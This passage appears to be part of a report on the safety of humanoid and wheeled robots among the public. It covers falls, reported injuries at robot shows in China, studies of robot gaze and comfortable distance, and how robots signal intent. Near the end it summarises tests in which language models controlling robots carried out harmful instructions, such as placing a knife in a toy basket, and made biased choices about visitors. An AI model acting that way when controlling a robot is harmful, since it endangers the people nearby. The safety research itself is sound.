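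Researchers have begun to train robots to limit the damage from falls they can't prevent. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a small neural network that monitors a full-size humanoid's movements for signs of such a fall. A second program, trained by trial and error in simulation, then takes over and spreads the impact over more time and more parts of the body. The robot used it when falling backwards, sideways and off a step, and after a rope tripped it at 3 m/s. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to absorb the blow by forming a triangle with its arm. It also learned to spread its legs, which lowers its centre of mass and reduces sliding. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft padding with learned falls in which the padded parts land first. Learning from demonstrated movements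 worked where ordinary trial and error often failed, but the method will need many more demonstrations to handle varied situations.

This work mainly aims to protect the robot. Padding and a longer impact would also help a person underneath, but spread legs and a braced arm cover more floor and could hit someone a plain fall would have missed. Predicting the fall also gives bystanders little warning. If the software recognises the fall at a lean of 15 degrees, the rod in the example reaches the floor about 0.6 seconds later.

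Prather and Keller suggest that a humanoid could stand still when someone comes close, in a pose from which it would fall away from that person if the power failed. A manufacturer could test this by pushing the robot and checking which way it falls. The pose suits a stage with the audience on one side, but if spectators surround the robot, it would fall towards someone in any direction.

### Wheels and fixed bases

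Fixed torsos and statically stable wheeled robots stay up without power, but someone can still push a wheeled one over. A sideways push of about 120 N at a height of 1.2 m is enough to tip a 60 kg robot whose wheels are 50 cm apart, so heavy batteries belong at the bottom.

A wheeled robot can also drive to places where it can do harm. In December 2020, a guide robot in a shopping mall in Fuzhou, China, reached an escalator, fell down it and knocked over passengers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 134*. In March 2024, a wheeled delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou hit a running child under four, who was cut above the eye. The People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) reports that a court ordered the restaurant to pay half of the damages. A reception robot therefore needs a limited driving area even if it cannot fall by itself.

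### Six reported injuries

| Date and place | What the robot was doing | Barrier | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025, science museum, Xiangyang | Spinning kick by remote control | None, according to the family | Girl of five: cut lip, four teeth lost |
| 3 February 2026, shopping mall, Chengdu | Show; it left its planned path | None | Elderly spectator: bruising |
| 21 March 2026, Shaanxi province | Dance routine | Cordon | Child: arm to the face |
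| March 2026, shopping mall, Linyi | Martial arts routine on a stage | Warning tape | Boy who crossed the tape: hit by a leg |
| Reported June 2026, amusement park, Xinjiang | Martial arts show | None | Boy: kicked in the belly, not seriously hurt |
| About September 2026, shopping mall, Hunan province | Dance; it walked at the audience and fell | No solid barrier | Mother: cut nose |

The Xiangyang case is the best documented. *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the Jiangsu newspaper outlet 紫牛新闻, relies on the account of the five-year-old girl's mother, who watched the security video several times. A kindergarten group stood around the robot. Under an operator's control, it came closer, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl, who had not moved, on the upper lip and knocked out one tooth. A second, loosened tooth also came out, and she later lost two more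 because of gum damage.

The museum told the newspaper that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and given a wrong command, and that the robot was in a training phase, not a scheduled show. The mother replied that the kindergarten had come to watch a robot perform. The operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, the company that ran the museum's exhibits. The company identified the robot as a Unitree product, according to the China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The family asked for the operator's training records and the robot's log but never received them. The parties settled about nine months after the accident.

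At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, an operator pressed the wrong button, confusing forward with reverse, and drove a robot into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer told People's Daily that the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors. The simplest way to keep an operator from starting a spinning kick by mistake is to delete the move from any robot that works among visitors.

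Four humanoids were performing on a stage in Linyi when one robot's leg hit a boy in the middle of a routine. Staff had put up warning tape and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article from the business outlet Yicai, reports the rental company's explanation that a robot cannot break off a routine in time once it has received the command. Balance is part of the problem, since a robot spinning on one leg has no stable pose in which to stop. Choreographers could build in a moment every second or two when both feet are on the floor and the robot checks whether it may continue. A child can still cross tape and reach the robot between checks, so the barrier has to be one that children cannot climb.

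The Xinjiang show took place at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden, according to China Newsweek. Many children were standing close when the robot, wearing a clown wig, kicked the boy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1. The mother complained that staff were slow to react (Zwiezen, 2026, *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*). The parents said that staff had been operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español (2026, *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora*).

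*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 N and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. But 100 N is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object at rest, and the force of an impact depends on speed. The figure may come from the torque of the robot's joints, which *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) puts at more than 100 newton metres. A 100 N kick would be below the 220 N workplace limit for a blow to the belly. In the contact model, however, a foot with an effective mass of 2 kg hitting a soft belly at 5 m/s produces nearly 700 N. That mass and speed are guesses, but they show that the press figure could be far too low.

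Lim also mentions a G1 that hit a child with its arm at a festival in "Shanxi" in March. This is probably the Shaanxi case, since the two neighbouring provinces have almost the same name in Latin letters. Asianet Newsable's *SHOCKING! Dancing Robot Hits Child During Public Show in China* (2026) dates the Shaanxi incident to 21 March, and OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) places it in a shopping mall. It is unclear which venue is correct. The Linyi incident was a separate event in Shandong province, where a robot's leg hit the child. NDTV reports that the Shaanxi robot was performing inside a cordon, that handlers pulled it away, and that it then carried on with its routine. The cordon left the front row within reach of the robot's arms.

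Both falls happened when robots left their planned positions. In Chengdu, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall moved off its path and collided with an elderly spectator, and both fell to the floor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Falling and Colliding": China’s Humanoid Robots Suffer Embarrassment on the Demo Stage*. In Hunan, a dancing robot walked towards the audience without warning and toppled. The Beijing Daily article *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (母, 2026) quotes a mother who was hit on the nose while shielding her four-year-old daughter with her body. She said there was no time to react and that no safety attendant stepped in.

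### What these robots were not doing

As far as the reports show, none of the six robots was sensing the people around it and responding to them. Staff were operating the robots in Xiangyang and Xinjiang, and the robots in Linyi and Shaanxi were playing back routines. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether tracking faces makes a robot safer or more dangerous. They show that these robots can injure a child's face, and a G1 that greets visitors has the same legs as one that dances. People may also come closer to a robot that seems friendly than to one that is kicking.

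A few incidents involved people who interacted directly with the robot. At a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, a Unitree H1 lunged at someone who had offered a handshake, according to OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025). OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) describes a dancing robot that grabbed a student in Xi'an in April 2026, apparently because of radio interference from drones. Nobody was hurt. In a Russian electronics shop, a customer pushed a humanoid, which kicked and punched until several employees restrained it, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026).

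"Attack" may be the wrong word for the last case. When a robot is shoved hard, its balance controller makes it step quickly and swing its arms, which could look very much like fighting in a narrow shop. If that is what happened, the robot was moving as it must to stay upright, and the error was to leave it standing among customers. Spectators' videos can't show which command caused a movement. The logs would show which explanation is right, but a law professor quoted in People's Daily points out that companies hold such data and injured people struggle to get it.

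Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these reports. One Chinese rental platform says it put on nearly 200 shows with almost 1,000 robots in the first week of October 2026, so six known injuries in about a year may be few for the number of shows. But minor injuries seldom make the news. A former robot operator told Yicai that colleagues had bumped into children during shows.

### Children and crowds

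Children are the main audience, and they are also the people a humanoid can hurt most. Families made up more than 80 percent of spectators at the October shows, according to the rental platform. In a Beijing park, children waved at a humanoid, touched its arm and ran after it when its operator led it back to a café. The manager of a shopping street told Beijing Daily that venues pay for this because parents follow the children.

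Some children also attack robots. In 2015 Brscic and colleagues reported that children in a Japanese shopping mall kept blocking a wheeled robot's way, and that some insulted, kicked or punched it. They combined a statistical model of when such abuse was likely with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could leave before trouble started. This reduced the abuse in the mall. A two-legged robot should not use this tactic, because it would be walking through a crowd of excited children, any of whom might push it.

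Obstruction is a safety problem in itself for a robot that balances by stepping. Even when they mean no harm, children who hug its legs or stand on its feet block the steps it needs to regain its balance, and a child who hangs on its arm pulls its centre of mass to the side.

Beijing Daily reporters found fixed fences at some venues and only tape at others, while a few relied on staff asking people to keep their distance. The former operator told Yicai that people can learn to operate a common model in an hour or two and need no licence. Zhou Di, a senior engineer in the Chinese science ministry's expert pool, also told Yicai that crowds often block a robot's sensors, so organisers cannot rely on the robot to avoid people. He called for solid barriers around any routine with kicks or swinging arms, limits on motor torque and range of movement, and a stop button within reach. He said many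 shows leave out the torque and movement limits because they make the performance less impressive.

One amusement park manager described stricter house rules to China Newsweek. Only four trained people may operate the robots, and each show has a safety attendant as well as an operator. Staff clear the area before any big movement, and the robot makes no large or fast movements while it interacts with children. The attendant should watch the crowd, because the operator is already watching the robot. If children press in from all sides, staff should stop the show and move them back before the robot takes another step.

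## How people react to a robot that looks at them

The evidence on how a robot's gaze affects people comes mostly from laboratory experiments, with a few trials in shops, streets and museums. The accidents at public shows provide little information about these effects.

### What a look does

When two people make eye contact, each can tell that the other has noticed them and may be ready to talk, as *Toward an Attentive Robotic Architecture* explains. Eye contact also helps people get feedback and take turns during a conversation. A robot's gaze has some of the same effects. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* cites an experiment in which people looked back at a robot more often when it looked at their faces more often.

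People also react physically to a robot's gaze. In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, Linnunsalo and Hietanen (2026) seated 113 adults at a window that turned clear for three seconds at a time to show NAO, a small humanoid, either facing them or with its head turned away. Skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, increased by 0.030 microsiemens when NAO faced them and by 0.021 when it did not, a small difference. Their smile muscles also became more active and their frown muscles relaxed. Their heart rate, which usually slows briefly when something catches the attention, did not differ. The reaction was therefore mild and, on average, probably pleasant.

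A robot's gaze is a weaker guide to its next action than a human's. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* found that people follow a robot's gaze less reliably than a human's, and only after making eye contact with it. The ability to follow a gaze also declines with age, according to *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2026). A robot that turns its head before its torso still gives a useful warning, but bystanders who have not made eye contact with it may miss the warning.

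### Slower decisions

In a well-known experiment on robot eye contact, *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity* (Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2021), 40 people played the game of Chicken against iCub, a child-sized humanoid. Two simulated cars drive towards each other, and each player chooses whether to give way or keep going. Before each move, participants had to look at iCub, which either met their eyes or looked away. It met their eyes in 70 percent of rounds for one group and looked away in 70 percent for the other. The robot's moves in the game did not depend on where it looked.

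In *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making*, Kompatsiari, Belkaid and colleagues (2022) found that people took longer to decide when the robot iCub met their eyes. They modelled a decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, and found that eye contact raised the threshold. Brain recordings also showed more synchronised alpha waves, which the researchers interpret as effort to suppress a distracting signal. Participants who mostly saw iCub look away were more likely to play for their own advantage. Eye contact can also have social benefits. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* cites experiments in which people found iCub more engaging when it met their eyes, and deceived it less often afterwards.

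*When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*, an article from the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), warns that a robot with social signals may distract people in factories or air traffic control. By inference, the same concern applies to a parent watching a toddler or a visitor about to cross a road, although the participants were told to look at the robot and the delay affected only a move in a game. Two easy precautions are to keep the robot away from kerbs, escalators and the tops of stairs, and to stop it from looking at a receptionist who is busy with something else.

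### Whether a look draws people closer

A robot's gaze affects physical safety if it brings people within reach of the robot's arms. Experiments suggest that whether it does depends on the person. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, tested 30 people as they approached a robot and as it approached them. When the robot's head pointed at their face instead of their legs, women wanted more distance from it, while men accepted less distance. People with experience of pets or robots let the robot come closer. The difference between women and men needs confirmation because the study had so few participants.

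Mumm and Mutlu (2011), in *Human-robot proxemics*, made a humanoid called Wakamaru likeable or unpleasant, and had it meet people's eyes or look away. Participants who disliked the robot stood farther away when it looked at them more, and they also told it less about themselves. Those who liked it kept the same distance either way. If a visitor steps back when the robot looks at them, the robot should therefore look away and not follow them.

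A robot as a whole clearly attracts people, especially children. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested three set-ups at the entrance of a Japanese bedding shop for four days each: no robot, a talking humanoid 28 cm tall, and the same robot on a display stand. The counts of groups below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Set-up | Groups passing | Groups that stopped | Of these, children without an adult | Of these, approached by staff |
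|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 20,180 | 147 | 4 | 29 |
| Robot | 21,938 | 328 | 95 | 44 |
| Robot on a stand | 20,035 | 497 | 200 | 24 |

Song's team did not vary the robot's gaze, so its voice, movements or novelty may explain the effect. The last two columns matter most for safety. The stand brought 50 times as many groups of unaccompanied children, yet staff approached slightly fewer groups than before. In interviews, staff said they had not wanted to interrupt a conversation between the robot and a customer. A venue with a larger robot should assign someone to step in, because it cannot assume that staff will do so on their own.

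### How close is comfortable

Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a two-legged humanoid walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s. The robot, a Booster T1, is 1.18 m tall and weighs about 30 kg. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to stretched out with the hands 45 cm in front of the torso.

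In the smaller of two rooms, people stopped the robot at an average of 62 cm with its arms down and 98 cm with its arms stretched out, measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. To respect the limits of 80 percent of participants, the robot would have to stop at 88 cm with its arms down and 147 cm with its arms out.

The arms added 45 cm to the robot's reach, but people added only 31 to 36 cm to their distance, so they let the hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than the torso. A designer who relies on visitors to keep clear of an outstretched arm will have less space in front of the hand than in front of the chest when the arms are not extended.

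People also tolerate a tall humanoid at close range. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 young adults chatted with Ameca, a 187 cm humanoid that follows people with its eyes. Average comfort on a ten-point scale was 8.32 at 2 m and 7.64 at half a metre, and no pair of distances differed significantly. The distance always went from far to near, so growing familiarity may have hidden some discomfort.

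### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety, or how safe a person feels near a robot, can be higher than actual safety. Eighty percent of participants accepted the Booster T1 at 0.88 m when its arms were down, although a robot 1.18 m tall can fall on someone at that distance. A humanoid of average height (1.63 m) could do so even at 1.47 m. Visitors half a metre from Ameca were mostly comfortable, although its arms could easily reach them. Visitors' comfort is therefore no basis for placing a barrier.

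People can also feel unsafe near a robot that avoids them correctly. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot in a corridor. They felt less safe when it waited until it was 2 or 4 m away and then abruptly gave way, so the researchers had it start moving aside at 8 m. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) reports only moderate correlations between people's comfort and physical measures such as the smallest distance between person and robot and the time left before a collision.

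Some fears are well founded. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a survey of 25 people in Korea, one respondent worried about a humanoid after seeing a video of one thrashing as it fell. Another felt uneasy because the robot's purpose was unclear, and a third said meeting one in the street at night would be very scary. Even an unfounded fear can cause an injury if someone jumps back onto a step or into a pushchair.

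### Measuring perceived safety

Researchers measure people's reactions to a robot with questionnaires, the distance people keep, and bodily signals such as pupil size. Gao and colleagues used all three in one experiment, and the results did not agree. In the narrower room, participants rated their comfort slightly lower and their pupils were larger, but they stopped the robot at about the same distance.

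Questionnaires are inexpensive, and researchers can use them to measure a specific feeling, such as whether the robot intruded on someone's personal space. But people may answer politely, and small changes in the set-up can alter the result. Linnunsalo and Hietanen note that some studies found that people felt better when someone met their eyes, while others found the opposite. Viewpoint also matters. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) showed people the same robot movements in virtual reality from above and through a pedestrian's eyes. Paths that seemed sociable from above could be much more disturbing up close, so an operator should not test a robot by showing people a video of the hall.

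The distance people keep from a robot is harder to fake, but it depends on what they are free to do. Gao's participants had a stop button, whereas a visitor in a queue may be unable to move away, and one who wants a photograph may stand close despite being nervous.

Skin conductance rises with arousal, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and measuring it takes electrodes, which are impractical in a busy hall. Pupil size is also ambiguous. In the wider room, Gao's participants had larger pupils when the robot's arms were down, the position they found most comfortable, than when its arms were stretched out. Kushina's team trained software to detect discomfort from eye-tracking data, and the best version was right 67 percent of the time. The team counted scores of about 8 out of 10 or higher as comfortable, whereas an earlier study of conversations between people required a 10. A public robot that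 used visitors' pupil size to judge their comfort could also come under the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

### From students to crowds, other cultures and children

None of the experiments on gaze or distance described here included children, although children stopped more readily than other visitors at the Japanese shop. Gao's participants were 25 years old on average and sat facing a robot roughly at their own eye level. A child 1.1 m tall would have to look up at a 163 cm humanoid, so 0.88 m cannot be assumed to be a comfortable distance for that child.

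In a crowd, a robot can look at only one person at a time, so other people see it look at someone else. Linnunsalo and Hietanen also had their participants watch NAO make eye contact with another person. This did not raise the participants' skin conductance, although their smile muscles became more active. The result suggests that a robot's look mainly arouses the person who receives it, but the study used a small robot behind a window, so the finding may not hold for a large robot in a crowd.

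Most passers-by may not react at all. In a street trial reported in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most commuters kept walking, and some of those who noticed the robot paused or took a photograph before leaving. A sound cue drew more attention but did not lead to significantly more interaction. A robot that starts talking to anyone who stands close and looks at it will also talk to people who only want to stare, as Blair and colleagues saw in the British church.

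Culture also affects how people react to robots, though the evidence does not concern gaze directly. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a picture of a cleaning robot. Japanese participants rated its physical threat at 3.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 among German participants. The two groups reported similar discomfort. A test in one country that asks only about discomfort could therefore miss a fear that matters in another.

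### Settings for eye contact and greetings

Andrade Chavez, Beiter and colleagues, who wrote the chapter on human-robot interaction in Prather and Keller's IEEE report, collected 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople. Respondents suggested that a robot turn its head towards a person and follow their movements to show it is aware of them. The report adds that people may feel uneasy if the robot is "staring", but doesn't specify how many seconds count as staring. The experiments above did not compare different lengths of eye contact, and the five-second limit in the table is one research team's design choice.

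There is better evidence for having a robot sometimes look away. In a 2014 experiment by Andrist and colleagues, people found a robot more thoughtful when it turned its head away at suitable moments. Turning away while its software prepares an answer also makes the wait seem more natural.

| Situation | Suggested starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor stands silently in front of the robot | Look for up to 5 seconds, then look away | Convention |
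| The software is preparing an answer | Look slightly to one side | Experiment |
| A visitor is reading, paying or deciding | Look at the screen or the object | Inferred from the iCub game |
| A visitor steps back | Look away and stay in place | Inferred from the Wakamaru experiment |
| A visitor comes closer | Lower the arms before they are within 1.5 m | Experiment with young adults |
| A fixed robot talks to a visitor | Mark a spot on the floor 1.5 m away | Experiments with young adults |
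| A wheeled robot meets someone in a corridor | Start moving aside at 8 m | Pilot study with ten people |
| Someone walks past | Look once for about a second, without speaking or following | Convention |

A two-legged robot needs enough distance from visitors to cover its fall zone, even if they would prefer to stand closer. A robot should speak only once someone has slowed down and turned towards it or, better, has stepped onto the marked spot. One that greets everyone would mostly bother people who do not want to talk. Behaviour in the shop supports this indirectly, as more than 97 percent of groups walked on even when the robot stood on its display stand.

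People also need a visible way to opt out. The simplest is a line on the floor, with a sign explaining that the robot looks only at people inside the line, and a route around the outside that is wide enough for a wheelchair. The controller ignores any face beyond the line. The camera can still capture people there, so the route should also stay out of its view where possible.

The sign should stand to one side, before the line. In the church, people who stopped to read the notice next to the robot blocked others, who decided not to wait. In a museum trial described in *NarraGuide* (2025), most bystanders who noticed a robot with a recording notice walked away, but a group of children danced in front of its camera and another child tried to block its path. Children who cannot read the sign can still learn the rule by watching, if the robot looks away as soon as someone steps back over the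 line.

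## What the robot shows and says

A robot can show visitors that it has noticed them by looking at them, but it needs lights, a screen or a voice to tell them that it is about to raise an arm or that the lift is out of order. The interaction chapter of Prather and Keller's IEEE report lists three purposes of communication, based on the 50 survey responses and on interviews with 12 people in the United States, none of them engineers. The first, which respondents named most often, is to show intent, so that people nearby can predict what the robot will do next. The second is to show the robot's state, such as its battery level or a fault. The third is to convey what the robot has registered about its task and surroundings, including the people near it.

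The chapter also distinguishes three types of communication. Explicit communication covers anything the robot does only to convey a message, such as flashing a light or speaking. Implicit communication lies in how the robot does something else, for example how smoothly it turns. External communication happens away from the robot, on signs, wall screens or staff devices. A reception robot might combine them like this:

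| Purpose | Explicit | Implicit | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A voice announces that an arm is about to rise | The torso starts to turn slowly | A sign shows how far the arms reach |
| State | The screen reads "Out of service" | The head hangs down | A message appears on a staff member's phone |
| Surroundings and task | The robot greets a visitor | The arms stop when someone comes close | A wall screen shows the area that the sensors cover |

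### Announcing a movement

Survey respondents suggested turn signals like a car's, light projected onto the floor ahead of the robot, arrows on a screen, a turn of the head, and phrases such as "on your left". Untrained people understand some of these signals much better than others.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people ten-second videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked them to choose its next action from six answers. Without any signal, 14 percent were right, about what random guessing would produce. Body language, such as leaning into a turn, raised this to 44 percent, lights to 58, a spoken phrase to 82 and the same phrase as text to 88. People were also slightly less confident in their answers with body language than with no signal. The team enlarged the robot's display in every video, and viewers had nothing else to attend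 to, so text would probably do worse in a busy hall.

Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not make predictions more accurate, although the IEEE respondents recommended combining several signals. Combining them is still worthwhile in public, because a visitor who cannot hear the voice may be able to read the screen.

Light signals can fail when people have only a second or two to work out what they mean. In an experiment described in *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), a robot met people head-on in a corridor 1.85 m wide and used an LED turn signal before moving to its left. It began the turn 2.75 m from the person, too late for anyone who had ignored the light to change course. The signal did not help because participants could not understand it. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019) mentions a remedy called a "passive demonstration",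 in which people see the signal in use before they need it. People waiting in a queue get such a demonstration by watching the robot serve others, but passers-by do not.

The robot's next movement is the most useful thing for it to announce. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that people in a hallway adjusted their walking less when the robot showed early on which side it would pass. Movement that revealed only the robot's final destination worked less well and took people more mental effort. One of the methods for showing the passing side still helped people who were busy with another task, although they no longer rated it differently from the alternatives. A robot should therefore announce "turning towards the door" without explaining why.

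Turning its head is a poor way for a robot to signal where it is going while it is talking to someone. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises an experiment in which people felt more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact than when it looked at its goal, and another in which people were more comfortable passing a robot that used indicator lights instead of gaze. The robot can keep facing the visitor and announce its movement with a voice or light.

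A three-word phrase takes about a second to say and people need roughly another second to react, so the robot should start moving about two seconds after the phrase begins. It should announce aloud only movements that could reach someone, such as raising an arm or driving off, because announcing every turn of the head would soon tire visitors and staff.

### The false signal of awareness

Survey respondents suggested that the robot give a short greeting, nod, or change the colour of a light to show that it has detected someone. Nobody proposed beeps for this purpose.

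When a robot turns its head toward visitors, they are likely to conclude that it sees them and will therefore avoid them, but either conclusion may be wrong. The eyes may be an animation while the camera sits on a stand beside the robot, as one did in Bonn. The program that turns the head may not be connected to the one that stops the arms. The protective sensors may even be off, as they reportedly were on the robot that drove into a glass panel in Shenzhen.

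*Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (Robinson et al., 2023) warns that people may assume a robot can see everything around it. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak et al., 2025) tested how well 41 people aged 18 to 30 could judge whether Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 m tall, could see particular objects on a table. Pepper's camera has a field of view of 54.4 degrees, compared with more than 180 for a person, so at a distance of 1 m it sees a strip only about 1 m wide.

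People judged correctly what the robot could see 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7, so few would have thought to ask what it could see. Participants wore headsets that could overlay virtual changes on the scene. Deeper eye sockets, which looked as if they blocked the robot's view to the sides, raised accuracy to 85 percent. Virtual blocks on the table at the edges of the camera's view raised it to 95 percent.

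The experiment concerned objects on a table, not people's safety, but an operator can apply the same idea by using paint or tape to mark the floor area that the protective sensors cover. Those sensors, not the face tracker, should control any light that visitors might read as "it has seen me". When a sensor failure stops the robot, it should also lower its head and darken its eyes, because a robot that still follows people with its gaze appears to be working normally.

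One simple sign is better than a display of everything the robot has detected. In an online survey reported in *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people who saw a visualisation of a robot's internal states became worse at explaining its errors because the extra information distracted them.

### Before and after a contact

Prather and Keller recommend clear, loud warnings of imminent contact, and louder ones for more dangerous robots. They also caution that buzzers and warning lights without an obvious meaning do not help untrained people. Some of their suggestions need care. For example, raising the hands is a natural human warning, but on a robot of average size it could bring a forearm level with a small child's face.

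Words can also be ambiguous. The report gives the example of a robot shouting "STOP", which could be an order to the visitor or a description of what the robot is doing. *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) compared messages containing only an action word with versions that added "ROBOT" to tell pedestrians who would act.

A spoken warning also takes time. An arm moving at 0.3 m/s covers 40 cm in 1.3 seconds, which is barely long enough to say "please step back", so the robot should stop before it speaks.

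The IEEE report proposes that after contact with a person, the robot acknowledge it, assess the situation and then respond, for instance by moving back or calling for help. In *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025), a researcher describes being hit by a robot that simply carried on, which made the encounter feel surreal.

After contact with a visitor, the robot should say a fixed message, such as "I touched you. I have stopped. A member of staff is coming." The control system should alert staff at the same time, without waiting for the visitor to answer. The robot could ask whether the person is hurt, but a crying child may not reply and software may misunderstand an adult, so a staff member still has to check.

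### Letters that people can read from 1.5 metres

Whether someone can read a letter depends on the angle it fills in their view. Ergonomists usually recommend 20 to 22 minutes of arc, where 60 minutes make one degree. The required height is

h = d × tan α

where d is the viewing distance and α the angle. For 20 minutes, tan α is 0.0058. Letters 4 mm high on a robot's chest are therefore comfortable to read only from about 0.7 m, which is within reach of many robots' arms. At 1.5 m, the distance suggested for the marked spot on the floor, they have to be about 9 mm high.

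The European accessibility standard for information technology, EN 301 549, is stricter. It requires a capital H to fill a visual angle of at least 0.7 degrees (42 arcminutes) on devices where users cannot enlarge the text, as quoted in *Using cap height and distance to calculate font size*.

| Viewing distance | Letter height at 20 minutes | Letter height at 42 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 4 mm | 9 mm |
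| 1.0 m | 6 mm | 12 mm |
| 1.5 m | 9 mm | 18 mm |
| 2.5 m | 15 mm | 31 mm |

But the supplier chooses the viewing distance. A supplier that specified 33 cm could meet the requirement with 4 mm letters, and visitors would have to stand almost against the robot's chest to read them. The operator should ask which distance the supplier used. ISO's *A method for estimating minimum legible font size* (2019) takes the reader's age into account but does not cover people with low vision.

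Large letters leave room for little text. A 10-inch tablet like the one in Bonn holds about eight lines of 33 characters, or some 45 words, with 9 mm capitals, but only about 11 words with 18 mm capitals. A two-sentence answer fits at 9 mm but usually not at 18 mm, so at the larger size the robot would have to show a summary and speak the rest.

Someone reading a chest screen is looking between the robot's arms, so the arms should stay still while text is on the screen. Software can detect whether text is displayed far more reliably than whether anyone is reading it. At 200 words a minute, 45 words take about 13 seconds to read, and slow readers may need twice as long. The robot should also say the text aloud so that nobody has to come closer to read it. A second screen on a stand beyond the arms' reach lets people read small text safely and is probably better for maps and long answers.

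### When a language model writes the answer

A fixed script can be out of date, but a language model can also invent an answer. The guide robot in *NarraGuide* sometimes gave remote visitors to a geology museum false information. If a robot has 200 conversations a day, answers four questions in each, and gets 1% of the answers wrong, it gives eight wrong answers a day. Most will be minor, such as a wrong date or painter, but one could send a wheelchair user to a staircase.

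Language models can also produce remarks that no curator would have written. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* describes how a technology museum's robot, which ran on a language model, said "I love you" to a researcher at a panel discussion.

Biased treatment is harder to notice because each visitor sees only their own conversation. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave two language models short descriptions of people and measured how likely each was to choose various robot actions. In one task, a museum robot had to decide which of two visitors to approach first. GPT-3.5 was on average 38 percentage points more likely to choose an American, Australian or British visitor than one of another nationality. When choosing a facial expression, it picked sadness for blind and paralysed people. Mistral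 7B, a small open model, picked disgust for Jewish, Muslim and Christian people.

The researchers also asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate harmful robot tasks. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user.

These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The bias test also relied on prompts that described the person. An operator can remove much of the problem by never passing a visitor's apparent age, origin or disability to the model, although a name or turn of phrase in the transcript may still reveal some of this.

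Newer tests show that models able to recognise a harmful request can still carry it out when they control a robot. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost arm and gave it instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. It refused none of 15 hazardous trials and completed the harmful action in four. When Grover added a step that asked the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 hazardous trials and none of the 15 harmless ones. The test covered only three tasks, but the result suggests that the model was able to judge the requests and had not been prompted to do so.

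*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) also concludes that refusals in chat do not carry over to robot control. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions to a simulated care robot, and on average they complied with 54.4 percent. The paper suggests that models refuse less readily when they have to answer in the rigid format of a robot command. *SayDo* (2026), which tested six models on 11 simulated tasks, warns that a good score does not certify a model as safe to use on a robot.

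AI models also have difficulty with a robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model that Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2025 broke at least 30 percent of the constraints in tasks that combined these limits with images. The original paper, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), says that such gaps have to close before AI can meet the reliability standards for safety functions.

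### Keeping the answers and the arms under control

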